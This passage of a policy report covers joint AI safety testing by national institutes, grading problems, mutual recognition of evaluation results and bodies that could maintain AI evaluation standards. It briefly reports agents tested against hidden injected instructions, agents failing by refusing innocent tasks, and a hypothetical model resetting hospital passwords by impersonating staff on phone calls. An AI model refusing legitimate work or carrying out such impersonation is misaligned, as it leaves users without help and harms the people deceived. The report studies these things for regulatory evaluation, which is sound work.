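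These figures include more than unsafe behavior, because the graders also failed an agent for refusing an innocent task or being unable to finish it. In English, about 30% of innocent tasks failed for one of these reasons. Agents could also look safe because they were incompetent. Canada's team found that both AI models resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they could not get the translated tools to work. The team expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A regulator can therefore learn little from a single pass rate, and a French team in the exercise recommended reporting each kind of task separately.

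Automated graders did worse than they had when grading chat answers. Grades from the two that Singapore used differed from human grades on 15% to 41% of tasks, most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

In the hacking half of the joint test, the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office ran two open-weight AI models, called Model E and Model F, on Cybench and on InterCode, an easier set of 79 tasks. They changed one setting at a time to see which settings affected the results.

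| What changed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Task set | The largest effect: Model E solved about 68% of InterCode and 11% of Cybench |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | Model E's average on InterCode fell by 39% from the lowest setting to the highest; Model F changed little |
| Limit on text processed, doubled | Almost no extra successes |
| Prompt wording | No significant effect |
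| One tool removed | No significant effect, because the agents found ways around it |
| Number of attempts | Uncertainty fell over the first five and then levelled off |

Seah and colleagues attribute the temperature effect to Model F in their closing summary, but to Model E in both their results and their statistical analysis.

Two other findings matter more for a regulator that sets thresholds. On about half of the InterCode tasks, the AI models succeeded in some of their ten attempts and failed in others, so two honest teams making one attempt each would often get different results. The test environment also had faults. In one task, the instructions gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed because of it. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. More capable AI models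 might have worked around these faults, but the faults probably lowered the scores, and a regulator could have mistaken some of the failures for evidence of safety.

### Who got to run the AI models

Adan and colleagues recorded what each institute did in each exercise. The leaders always ran the AI models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya and Canada have no documented run in any exercise. Kenya wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July exercise, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own tools.

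An institute in that position can find errors in translation and grading, but it cannot check the settings or repeat a run that looks wrong. Published reports may leave out some of the work, and Adan and colleagues acknowledge they cannot tell whether Canada or Kenya chose its role. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the AI models and lead at least one part of the exercise.

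### A procedure for joint tests

Two regulators could turn these lessons into a routine:

1. Write down the settings before the test. They should include the exact version of the AI model, the prompts, the temperature, the length limits, the number of attempts and the rule for extracting an answer. A short trial on a handful of tasks shows which settings suit that AI model.
2. Have a person or a capable AI model solve every task in the test environment, with the same tools that the tested AI model will get. This would have caught the misnamed file.
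3. Run the test on two platforms, and exchange the code and the full logs. A single shared platform is quicker, as the Network found, but a fault in it affects everyone's score equally and nobody notices. Singapore's low maths score stood out only because two other teams had run the same questions.
4. Have people grade a sample without seeing the AI model's name or the automated grade, and report how many bad answers the automated grader missed.
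5. Explain any gap before publishing.

Suppose Regulator A reports that an AI model broke into a network in 40 of 100 attempts, and Regulator B reports 60 of 100. B's grading software regrades A's transcripts and counts 55 successes. Differences in grading therefore account for 15 of the 20 points, and differences between the runs account for the other 5. With 100 attempts each, a 5-point difference could easily be chance, so the regulators can stop looking for its cause. They should read the transcripts that the two graders scored differently and agree on what counts as a break-in.

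If two regulators' scores differ because of a choice, such as how much help to give the AI model, they should publish both scores and the reason for the gap. If they can't explain the gap in time, they should publish both scores and say that it is unexplained. Teams in the pilot met weekly for about two months, and a regulator that thinks an AI model is dangerous can't wait that long to give a warning.

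### Accepting data about chemicals

Running every test twice is expensive, and regulators in other fields have found ways to avoid it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its Mutual Acceptance of Data system for chemicals in 1981. A participating country must accept a safety study from another if the laboratory followed the OECD's test guidelines and principles of good laboratory practice.

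The guidelines specify how to run each kind of test, and the principles cover the conduct of the laboratory. The laboratory must write a plan before the study starts, name one person responsible for the study, have it checked by staff who do not work on it, and keep the raw data so that an inspector can reconstruct the result. US regulators introduced such rules in the 1970s after discovering careless and fraudulent studies, most notoriously at the contractor Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories.

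Each government inspects the laboratories on its own territory, and teams from other countries periodically check the quality of those inspections. The system covers all OECD members and several other countries, including Brazil, India, Singapore and South Africa. It spares laboratory animals as well as saving money. In 2019, the OECD estimated that its own chemical safety work, with this system at its core, saved governments and companies about €309 million a year, though that figure depends on how many studies companies would otherwise have repeated.

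Its main limit is that it covers only tests with an agreed guideline, and a new method can wait years for one. Inspectors check whether a laboratory did the study properly and recorded it honestly, but that doesn't show it was the right study to do.

Countries accept the data but make their own decisions about risk. The EU withdrew approval for the weedkiller atrazine in 2004, mainly because it could exceed the EU's strict limit for any pesticide in groundwater. American farmers still use it. EU and American regulators can read the same toxicity studies and disagree about how much atrazine is acceptable in water.

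### Accepting certificates for security products

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement goes further, because its members accept each other's results. It covers products such as firewalls and operating systems. A vendor pays a licensed laboratory to evaluate the product, a national body checks the work and issues a certificate, and the other members recognise it. The vendor therefore pays for one evaluation instead of one for each country. About thirty countries belong; roughly half issue certificates, and the rest only accept them. Members that issue certificates inspect each other at least every five years, partly by following a real evaluation.

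The Common Criteria rank evaluations from level 1 to level 7 by how thoroughly the laboratory examined the product. A higher level does not mean a more secure product. Before 2014, members recognised certificates up to level 4. Since then, they have generally recognised them only up to level 2. Recognition can still reach level 4 if the product meets a "collaborative protection profile", a set of requirements that experts from several countries write together for one type of product.

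Members narrowed the arrangement because deeper evaluations depended more on the evaluator's judgement, which varied between laboratories. Vendors could also write their own security claims, so two firewalls rated at the same level might have faced different tests. A protection profile removes much of that freedom by listing the threats the product must withstand and the activities the evaluator must carry out.

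Toxicologists can exchange data without agreeing on what level of risk is acceptable, but security agencies that wanted to exchange detailed verdicts first had to write down a common threat model for each type of product.

### The 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States

The EU and the United States signed a mutual recognition agreement in 1998 that covered six sectors. Each side kept its own rules, but bodies on the exporting side would check products against the importing side's rules, and the importing regulator would accept the result.

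| Sector | What happened | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Telecommunications equipment | Worked | Regulators already relied on private laboratories |
| Electromagnetic interference | Worked | Instruments measure it against fixed limits |
| Recreational boats | Came into operation | The rules were narrow and technical |
| Electrical safety | Stalled | The US workplace safety agency insisted on approving laboratories itself |
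| Medical devices | Stalled | The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) never finished building confidence in European assessors |
| Inspections of medicine factories | Stalled, then worked under new terms from 2017 | The FDA first needed legal authority and evidence about European inspectors |

The agreement worked where the test was little more than an instrument reading and the regulator had already delegated testing to private bodies. It stalled where the law held an agency responsible for people's safety and the agency did not trust foreign inspectors to share that responsibility. These agencies were reluctant to carry out what trade officials had negotiated.

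The FDA took years to start relying on European inspections of medicine factories. Congress gave it clear authority to rely on foreign inspections in 2012, and from 2014 its staff observed European audits of national inspectorates. The US and the EU revised their agreement in 2017. The FDA then assessed the inspectorates country by country, approving the last of the EU's 28 in July 2019. It now accepts their inspection reports but can still inspect a factory itself, and it decides which medicines can be sold in the US.

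Evaluating AI is more like evaluating medicines than telephones, because it requires judgement and a missed danger could be severe. A regulator such as the EU AI Office should therefore check whether its law lets it rely on a foreign test, before negotiators spend years on an agreement it can't use.

### Could AI evaluations be split between data and decisions?

Regulators could accept some parts of an AI evaluation from abroad as easily as a toxicity study. These parts are the records of what happened, including the version, the settings, the transcripts and the outcome of every attempt. Each regulator can still decide for itself how likely an attack is and how much risk is acceptable. In the earlier hacking example, A and B could apply different limits to the same list of attempts, but B could not learn from A's attempts through a chat window what the AI model could do with hacking tools.

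Toxicologists have a similar problem, because people encounter a chemical in different amounts. Their guidelines for long studies usually require at least three doses, so that a regulator can look at the range relevant to its public. An AI guideline could require testing at several levels of effort.

| Level of effort | Break-ins in an invented test |
|---|---|
| Chat window only | 2% |
| Hacking tools attached | 15% |
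| Hacking tools and expert prompting | 40% |

A would read the first row and B the last, and neither would have to accept the other's threat model. The test would cost more than a single run, but probably less than two separate evaluations, because A and B would share the preparation. This wouldn't help with studies of human volunteers, where A and B need different people.

Like the security agencies, regulators could then accept whole verdicts only where they have written down a common threat. For most threats, they could start by accepting each other's data.

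### Where recognition would fail

Regulators find it hard to accept results from a foreign test with secret questions, because they can't judge whether the questions are any good. The classified American benchmark for hacking is an extreme case. But if evaluators publish the questions, developers can train an AI model on the answers. Close partners can lend each other a secret test, as France did when it let the UK run its internal hacking set. Other regulators could send the evaluator some reference AI models whose abilities they already know, without saying which is which, and see whether the secret test ranks them correctly.

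Access is also unequal, because developers often give the American centre AI models with reduced safeguards, while another country's institute may see only the public product. Recognition would then be mostly one-way, with that institute relying on the American centre's results. Many countries in the Common Criteria arrangement accept one-way recognition, but they can buy a certified firewall and take it apart. An institute without access to the AI model can't check the results in a similar way. Any recognised report should therefore state what access the evaluator had and for how long, and regulators could require developers to give a second institute the same access on request.

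AI models also change much faster than chemicals. A ten-year-old study of atrazine still describes the same chemical. If an evaluation takes ten weeks and the developer updates the AI model every four, the published result describes a version at least two updates old. Buyers of certified security products face the same problem, because a certificate covers the tested version, which may lack the latest fixes. Regulators could accept a result for later versions as long as the developer reruns a short, fixed set of tasks after each update, and require a full test if the score changes by more than chance would explain.

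The hardest failure to prevent is a developer choosing its own evaluator. Suppose an AI model has a dangerous capability that a good laboratory detects 80% of the time and a weak one 40%. By choosing the weak one, the developer raises its chance of a clean result from 20% to 60%. If every country must accept that result, the weakest laboratory sets the standard for all of them. A government that wants to attract developers, or to protect its own, may not be eager to improve its laboratory.

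Even when laboratories are good, a developer can test at several and show regulators only the best result. If it goes to three, each with an independent 80% detection rate, its chance of at least one clean result is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Regulators could require developers to register each test before it starts and send every result, including failures, to every regulator. They could also assign laboratories at random. Members of the agreement should recognize laboratories individually, so that they can suspend one without ending the agreement, although an international body could instead certify whole jurisdictions.

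Regulators can also check a sample of any laboratory's work. If a laboratory has misgraded 10% of its transcripts, a foreign regulator that rereads 30 at random has about a 96% chance of finding at least one mistake. Rereading transcripts is a more reliable check than rerunning tests, because a model may succeed today on a task that it genuinely failed last week. With an open-weight model, the foreign regulator can do both, since it can download the exact version that the laboratory tested. Results from automated tests of open-weight models, with full logs, are therefore probably the easiest for regulators to start recognising.

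## Choosing who writes, keeps and revises the standard

Regulators who have tested together and accepted some of each other's data still need somebody to maintain the text of their standard. Developers release new AI models every few months, so whoever maintains it will revise it often, and each revision can reopen the dispute about threats.

Some bodies already do part of this work, and governments, researchers and developers have proposed others.

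| Body | Who decides | Who pays | Access to AI models | Do results bind? | When threat models differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Network | Ten governments' testing bodies, by agreement | Each member pays its own staff | Whatever each member has at home | No | Members leave the point open |
| ISO and IEC | National standards bodies, by vote | Membership fees, sales of standards, the experts' employers | None | Only if a law or contract refers to the standard | A large majority can overrule a small minority |
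| CEN and CENELEC | European national standards bodies, by vote | Much the same, plus EU grants | None | National bodies must adopt the standard; developers may use it to show compliance | As above, with exceptions for national law |
| International AI Organization (proposed) | A board including the leading AI states | A founding group of states | Mainly through home regulators | Yes, through trade | Only an agreed minimum is common |
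| UN-linked institution (proposed) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | States would meet when an AI model crosses a threshold |
| Developers' body (planned) | Leading developers; membership undecided | Mostly industry | Its members own them | Undecided | Undecided |

### The Network and the formal standards organisations

Governments set up the Network to exchange knowledge more than to make rules. In the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), the founding governments affirmed the need for a "reliable, interdisciplinary, and reproducible body of evidence". The UK government described the aim as "complementarity and interoperability", meaning that members' work should fit together without being identical. A regulator can therefore join regardless of what it believes about threats, but no member has to run a test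 just because the other nine want it.

ISO and IEC, the main global bodies for technical standards, have a joint committee on AI called SC 42. National standards bodies, including those of the United States and China, vote in it, so it is one of the few places where both countries already write AI standards under the same rules. Many of the experts who draft the texts work for companies that can afford to send them.

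An ISO/IEC standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions don't count. If ten participating members vote and nobody else does, the proposal needs eight votes in favour, because with seven, 30% would be against.

ISO and IEC also disregard a negative vote that comes without technical reasons. This is useful when members disagree about threats, because a regulator that thinks a threat is unlikely has to say what is wrong with the test for its negative vote to count. The rule may also tempt that regulator to invent a technical complaint.

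In the EU, the European Commission can ask CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, to write standards that support a law. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the EU's *Official Journal*, regulators presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers. The AI Act lets developers of general-purpose AI rely on the Code of Practice until such a standard exists. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described CEN-CENELEC, NIST and the government institutes as already working out the technical details of evaluations. European standards bodies could therefore decide what counts as an adequate test for American and Chinese developers who sell in the EU.

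Formal standards organisations are slow, though. ISO normally allows 18 to 36 months for a project and reviews a published standard at least every five years. That is acceptable for definitions and reporting rules, which change little. Tasks and thresholds go out of date much faster, so a formal standard should refer to a separate list of them that evaluators can update without a new ballot.

### Certifying countries

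*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. The organization would work with national regulators to write minimum standards, then check whether each country had put them into law and could enforce them. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, does something similar when it judges countries by 11 outcomes.

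Other states would enforce the decision through trade. They could ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to export specialised chips to those countries. Developers would still deal with their home regulator, so foreign inspectors would have fewer chances to learn the developers' secrets. A small country without its own testers could ask the organisation to monitor developers on its behalf.

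The organisation could also refuse to certify any country that does not apply the trade ban itself. Governments would then need political will to avoid punishing a country that breaks the agreement, whereas they normally need it to punish one. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if a key state left, a cascade of others could follow.

For example, a country earns 100 million a year selling AI products in four markets that require certification: 40 million in each of two large markets and 10 million in each of two small ones. Certification costs it 50 million. If one large market drops the requirement, certification still protects sales of 60 million, and the country stays. If the second large market also drops it, certification protects only 20 million, and the country leaves.

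Trade sanctions would bring in states that don't believe in the threat. Such a state might pass the right law but put little effort into testing, and certifiers could check the law much more easily than the effort. Many countries also have little in place to certify. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Certifiers would have to fail most countries or set a low standard at first.

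A more basic difficulty is that Trager and colleagues intend the system for states that already agree sufficiently on minimum standards, so it would enforce an agreement about threats but not help states reach one. They suggest that aligned states could apply stricter standards among themselves, and that a state with secret knowledge could recommend a standard without giving the technical explanation. But a sceptical regulator would learn little from such a recommendation, because a state might make the same one just to burden foreign competitors.

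Belfield's only sanction would be on chips. Under his plan, an International AI Agency would grow out of the Network, and countries without a certified regime could not import the most advanced chips. Chips are easier to control than software. He notes that many steps in their supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each kind of controlled nuclear equipment has 6 to 59 manufacturers. He acknowledges that the plan would be much less useful if developers learned to train powerful AI models with far less computing power. It would also be hard to win support from China, whose national safety framework already lists export controls on chips as a risk.

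### The Call for Control and the UN panel

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a proposal for a UN-linked institution on 21 September 2026. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published by the President of the Republic of Finland, the signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give qualified independent evaluators enough access. They also want governments and regional organisations to coordinate common standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification, and convene states when AI models cross capability thresholds.

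Press reports differ on how many countries signed. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries and the European Commission, while The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* counted 20 and the EU. The published list has 22 signatures, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so it represents 20 countries and the Commission. Other leaders can still add their names.

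The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India had not signed by 22 September, according to Stanciuc. Only five of the Network's ten members appear on the original list: Australia, Canada, the EU, Kenya and Singapore. The absent members include the US and the UK, which have the best-known testing centres. France has a separate initiative, President Macron's Paris Call. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it in November and promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French group CeSIA objected that it lacks effective enforcement, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

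Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* points out that the Call for Control is not binding, creates no agency and specifies no thresholds. Matthias Spielkamp of the German civil rights group AlgorithmWatch objects that a global agreement would take years to negotiate, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants governments to enforce existing European law and laws against hacking now. But governments can enforce those laws while negotiating an agreement, and existing laws don't settle what a common test should contain.

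Convening states seems the most promising part of the proposal for regulators who disagree about threats, because a sceptical government can attend a meeting without conceding that the threat is real. The governments would still have to decide who determines that an AI model has crossed a threshold. If only the developer's home state can do this, it can avoid an unwelcome meeting by not testing the model. If any state can do it, a sceptical government may face so many meetings that it stops attending.

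The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, established in 2025, could narrow disagreements about facts before anyone votes. It released its first thematic brief on the day of the Call. The Straits Times reports that the panel also called that day for safeguards to be adapted because current ones are "unravelling". According to Asianet Newsable, UN Secretary-General António Guterres encouraged experts from developers and safety institutes to engage with the panel.

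A general warning like this one may prompt governments to act, but Regulators A and B can't learn from it whether to worry about amateurs or trained teams. The panel could help them more by listing the findings all its members accept and giving a range of probabilities for the rest. The regulators would still hold rival beliefs, but they would at least stop arguing about whether an incident happened.

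### Should developers write the tests?

OpenAI announced on 15 September 2026 that it was working with two other developers, Anthropic and Google, on a standards body of their own, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites unnamed sources who expected the three to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. The companies do not appear to have founded it yet.

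*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) describes the planned authority as modelled on FINRA, the private body that oversees American brokers. According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, the authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. The planners had not decided whether it should run tests itself. Some doubted that the US government's centre had the resources to test increasingly complex AI models.

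Developers have advantages as authors. They know their AI models best, can try a test on them before any outsider has access, and can pay for staff that governments struggle to hire. Their standard could also apply in every country where they sell, without a treaty.

The main objection to letting developers propose the tests is that they would choose which dangers to test for. Suppose a developer tries its AI model on 20 candidate tests and proposes the 15 that the model passed. Every test in the resulting standard may be sound, but regulators would never hear about the five failures. Developers should therefore have to disclose the tests they considered and dropped.

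Rivals also worry about competition. The developer Cohere raised the prospect of a "cartel", according to The Straits Times. Critics cited by 李 fear that developers of open models would struggle to take part in writing the rules. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek exemptions from competition law while lobbying for new regulations, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He warned that people could see this as "moat digging".

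The comparison with FINRA is also incomplete. Most American brokers that deal with the public must join FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. No government agency would oversee the planned AI body in this way. Trager and colleagues quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared inspections to those of a lift, where a sign saying the owner had inspected it might be less credible than one from an outside inspector. Developers can still usefully supply tasks and software, as long as regulators choose the attacker and the threshold.

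### How many votes a new test should need

Whichever body keeps the standard, its members need a rule for adding a test that some of them consider pointless. In this example, ten regulators vote independently, each voting for a useful test 80% of the time and for a useless one 30% of the time. The last column is for the case where two of the ten have such firm beliefs that they always vote against the test.

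| Votes needed | Chance of adding a useful test | Chance of adding a useless test | Chance of adding a useful test with two firm sceptics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Over 99% | 62% | Over 99% |
| 6 | 97% | 5% | 80% |
| 8 | 68% | 0.2% | 17% |
| 10 | 11% | Almost 0 | 0 |

A unanimity rule keeps out useless tests but also most useful ones, and a single firm sceptic blocks every addition. A simple majority does much better in this example. It would do worse if the regulators had all read the same flawed study, because they would then all make the same mistake. Their votes are better evidence when each regulator has run its own trial.

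A majority vote can't convince the outvoted members that a test is sound, as the Codex vote on hormones showed. The number of votes a decision needs should therefore depend on what it requires members to do. Three votes could be enough to start a cheap trial of a new test. Eight would be reasonable for a reporting rule that every member must follow. For a rule that obliges a government to keep an AI model off the market, it seems best to bind only the governments that agree to it, since the others would probably not comply.

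### Additions, dissent, expiry and exit

Outvoted members are more likely to stay if they can add their own tests. CEN and CENELEC allow a country to record a deviation where its existing law conflicts with a European standard. Australia, which signed the Call for Control, is planning larger additions. On 10 November 2026, its government announced mandatory rules for frontier AI companies and a new regulator to enforce them, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Companies would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, but the government has not yet set thresholds. If ten countries each add tests, a developer may face almost as many as before, so members should at least have to accept the shared data before asking for more.

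A member that loses a vote should also be able to publish its reasons and a prediction with the standard. For example, a sceptic might write that, in its first year, the new test will flag no AI model that existing tests miss. If it flags three such models, the other members can raise those cases with the sceptic, and if it flags none, the sceptic has a good argument for dropping the test.

A test with an expiry date continues only if its supporters gather enough votes to renew it, whereas a permanent test stays until its critics gather enough to remove it. If renewal required unanimity, one sceptic could end any expiring test by refusing to renew it. Members should therefore combine expiry dates with a majority vote on renewal, and schedule the vote for soon after the results come in.

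Expiry dates also make emergency revisions easier to accept. Members could let any three regulators add a test immediately for 180 days, after which it would lapse unless six voted to keep it. By the figures above, a three-vote threshold would admit most useless tests, so this procedure suits only tests that are inexpensive to run. During the 180 days, other members could receive the results without having to act on them.

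Members also need to agree on how to leave. A sceptical regulator will join more readily if it can leave at short notice, but the others will then hesitate to close their own laboratories and depend on its tests. A notice period of one testing cycle would give them time to replace its work. Members could let a regulator drop one test while keeping the rest, so that a dispute about biology doesn't end cooperation on hacking. Members should stay bound to secrecy after they leave, or they could publish test questions that the others still use.

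### One new threat in two bodies

Suppose Regulator C finds that an AI model can phone a hospital's help desk, imitate an employee and get a password reset. It succeeded in 12 of 40 staged calls to hospitals that had agreed to take part. The shared hacking test misses this because it covers only attacks on software.

If C belongs to the Network, it can send its recordings and methods to the other members within days. Three repeat the calls in their own languages over the next two months. Two get similar results, and the third sees almost no successes because its hospitals call employees back before resetting a password. The other six decline to take part, arguing that a human scammer succeeds just as often, so the AI model adds nothing.

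C replies that a swindler can make perhaps 30 calls a day, while the AI model can make thousands. The two sides now know they disagree about whether volume matters, and they can look for evidence on how many calls a hospital would receive before it noticed. The Network can publish the results alongside the six members' objection. It can't make the six run the test, and its July 2026 guidance covers only automated evaluations, so C has to write the procedure itself. But if the developer learns of the problem and fixes it everywhere, all ten countries benefit within a few months.

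In the ISO/IEC committee, C can't make the proposal itself and has to persuade its national standards body to do so. The project needs support from two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and at least five members have to offer experts, so the four countries that ran the calls are not enough. If a fifth joins them, two members vote against and three abstain, the project goes ahead with five of the seven votes cast (71%). Members that doubt the threat but don't mind others studying it can therefore help by abstaining.

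The experts then need about two years to write the text. If the final vote is seven to three, the proposal fails as an international standard, but the committee can publish it as a technical specification, which needs only the two-thirds majority. By then the AI model from C's calls will probably be obsolete. The text will remain useful if it describes how to get consent, compare an AI model with human callers and record the results, but lets the evaluator choose the model and hospital procedure. Buyers and courts in every member country could then refer to it.

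C would do best to start in the Network, because it is faster, and take the tested method to the committee later. But China, which has a vote in the committee, is not in the Network, so its experts might not see the method until it was nearly finished. They could then reasonably ask to repeat the calls in Chinese hospitals before approving it.
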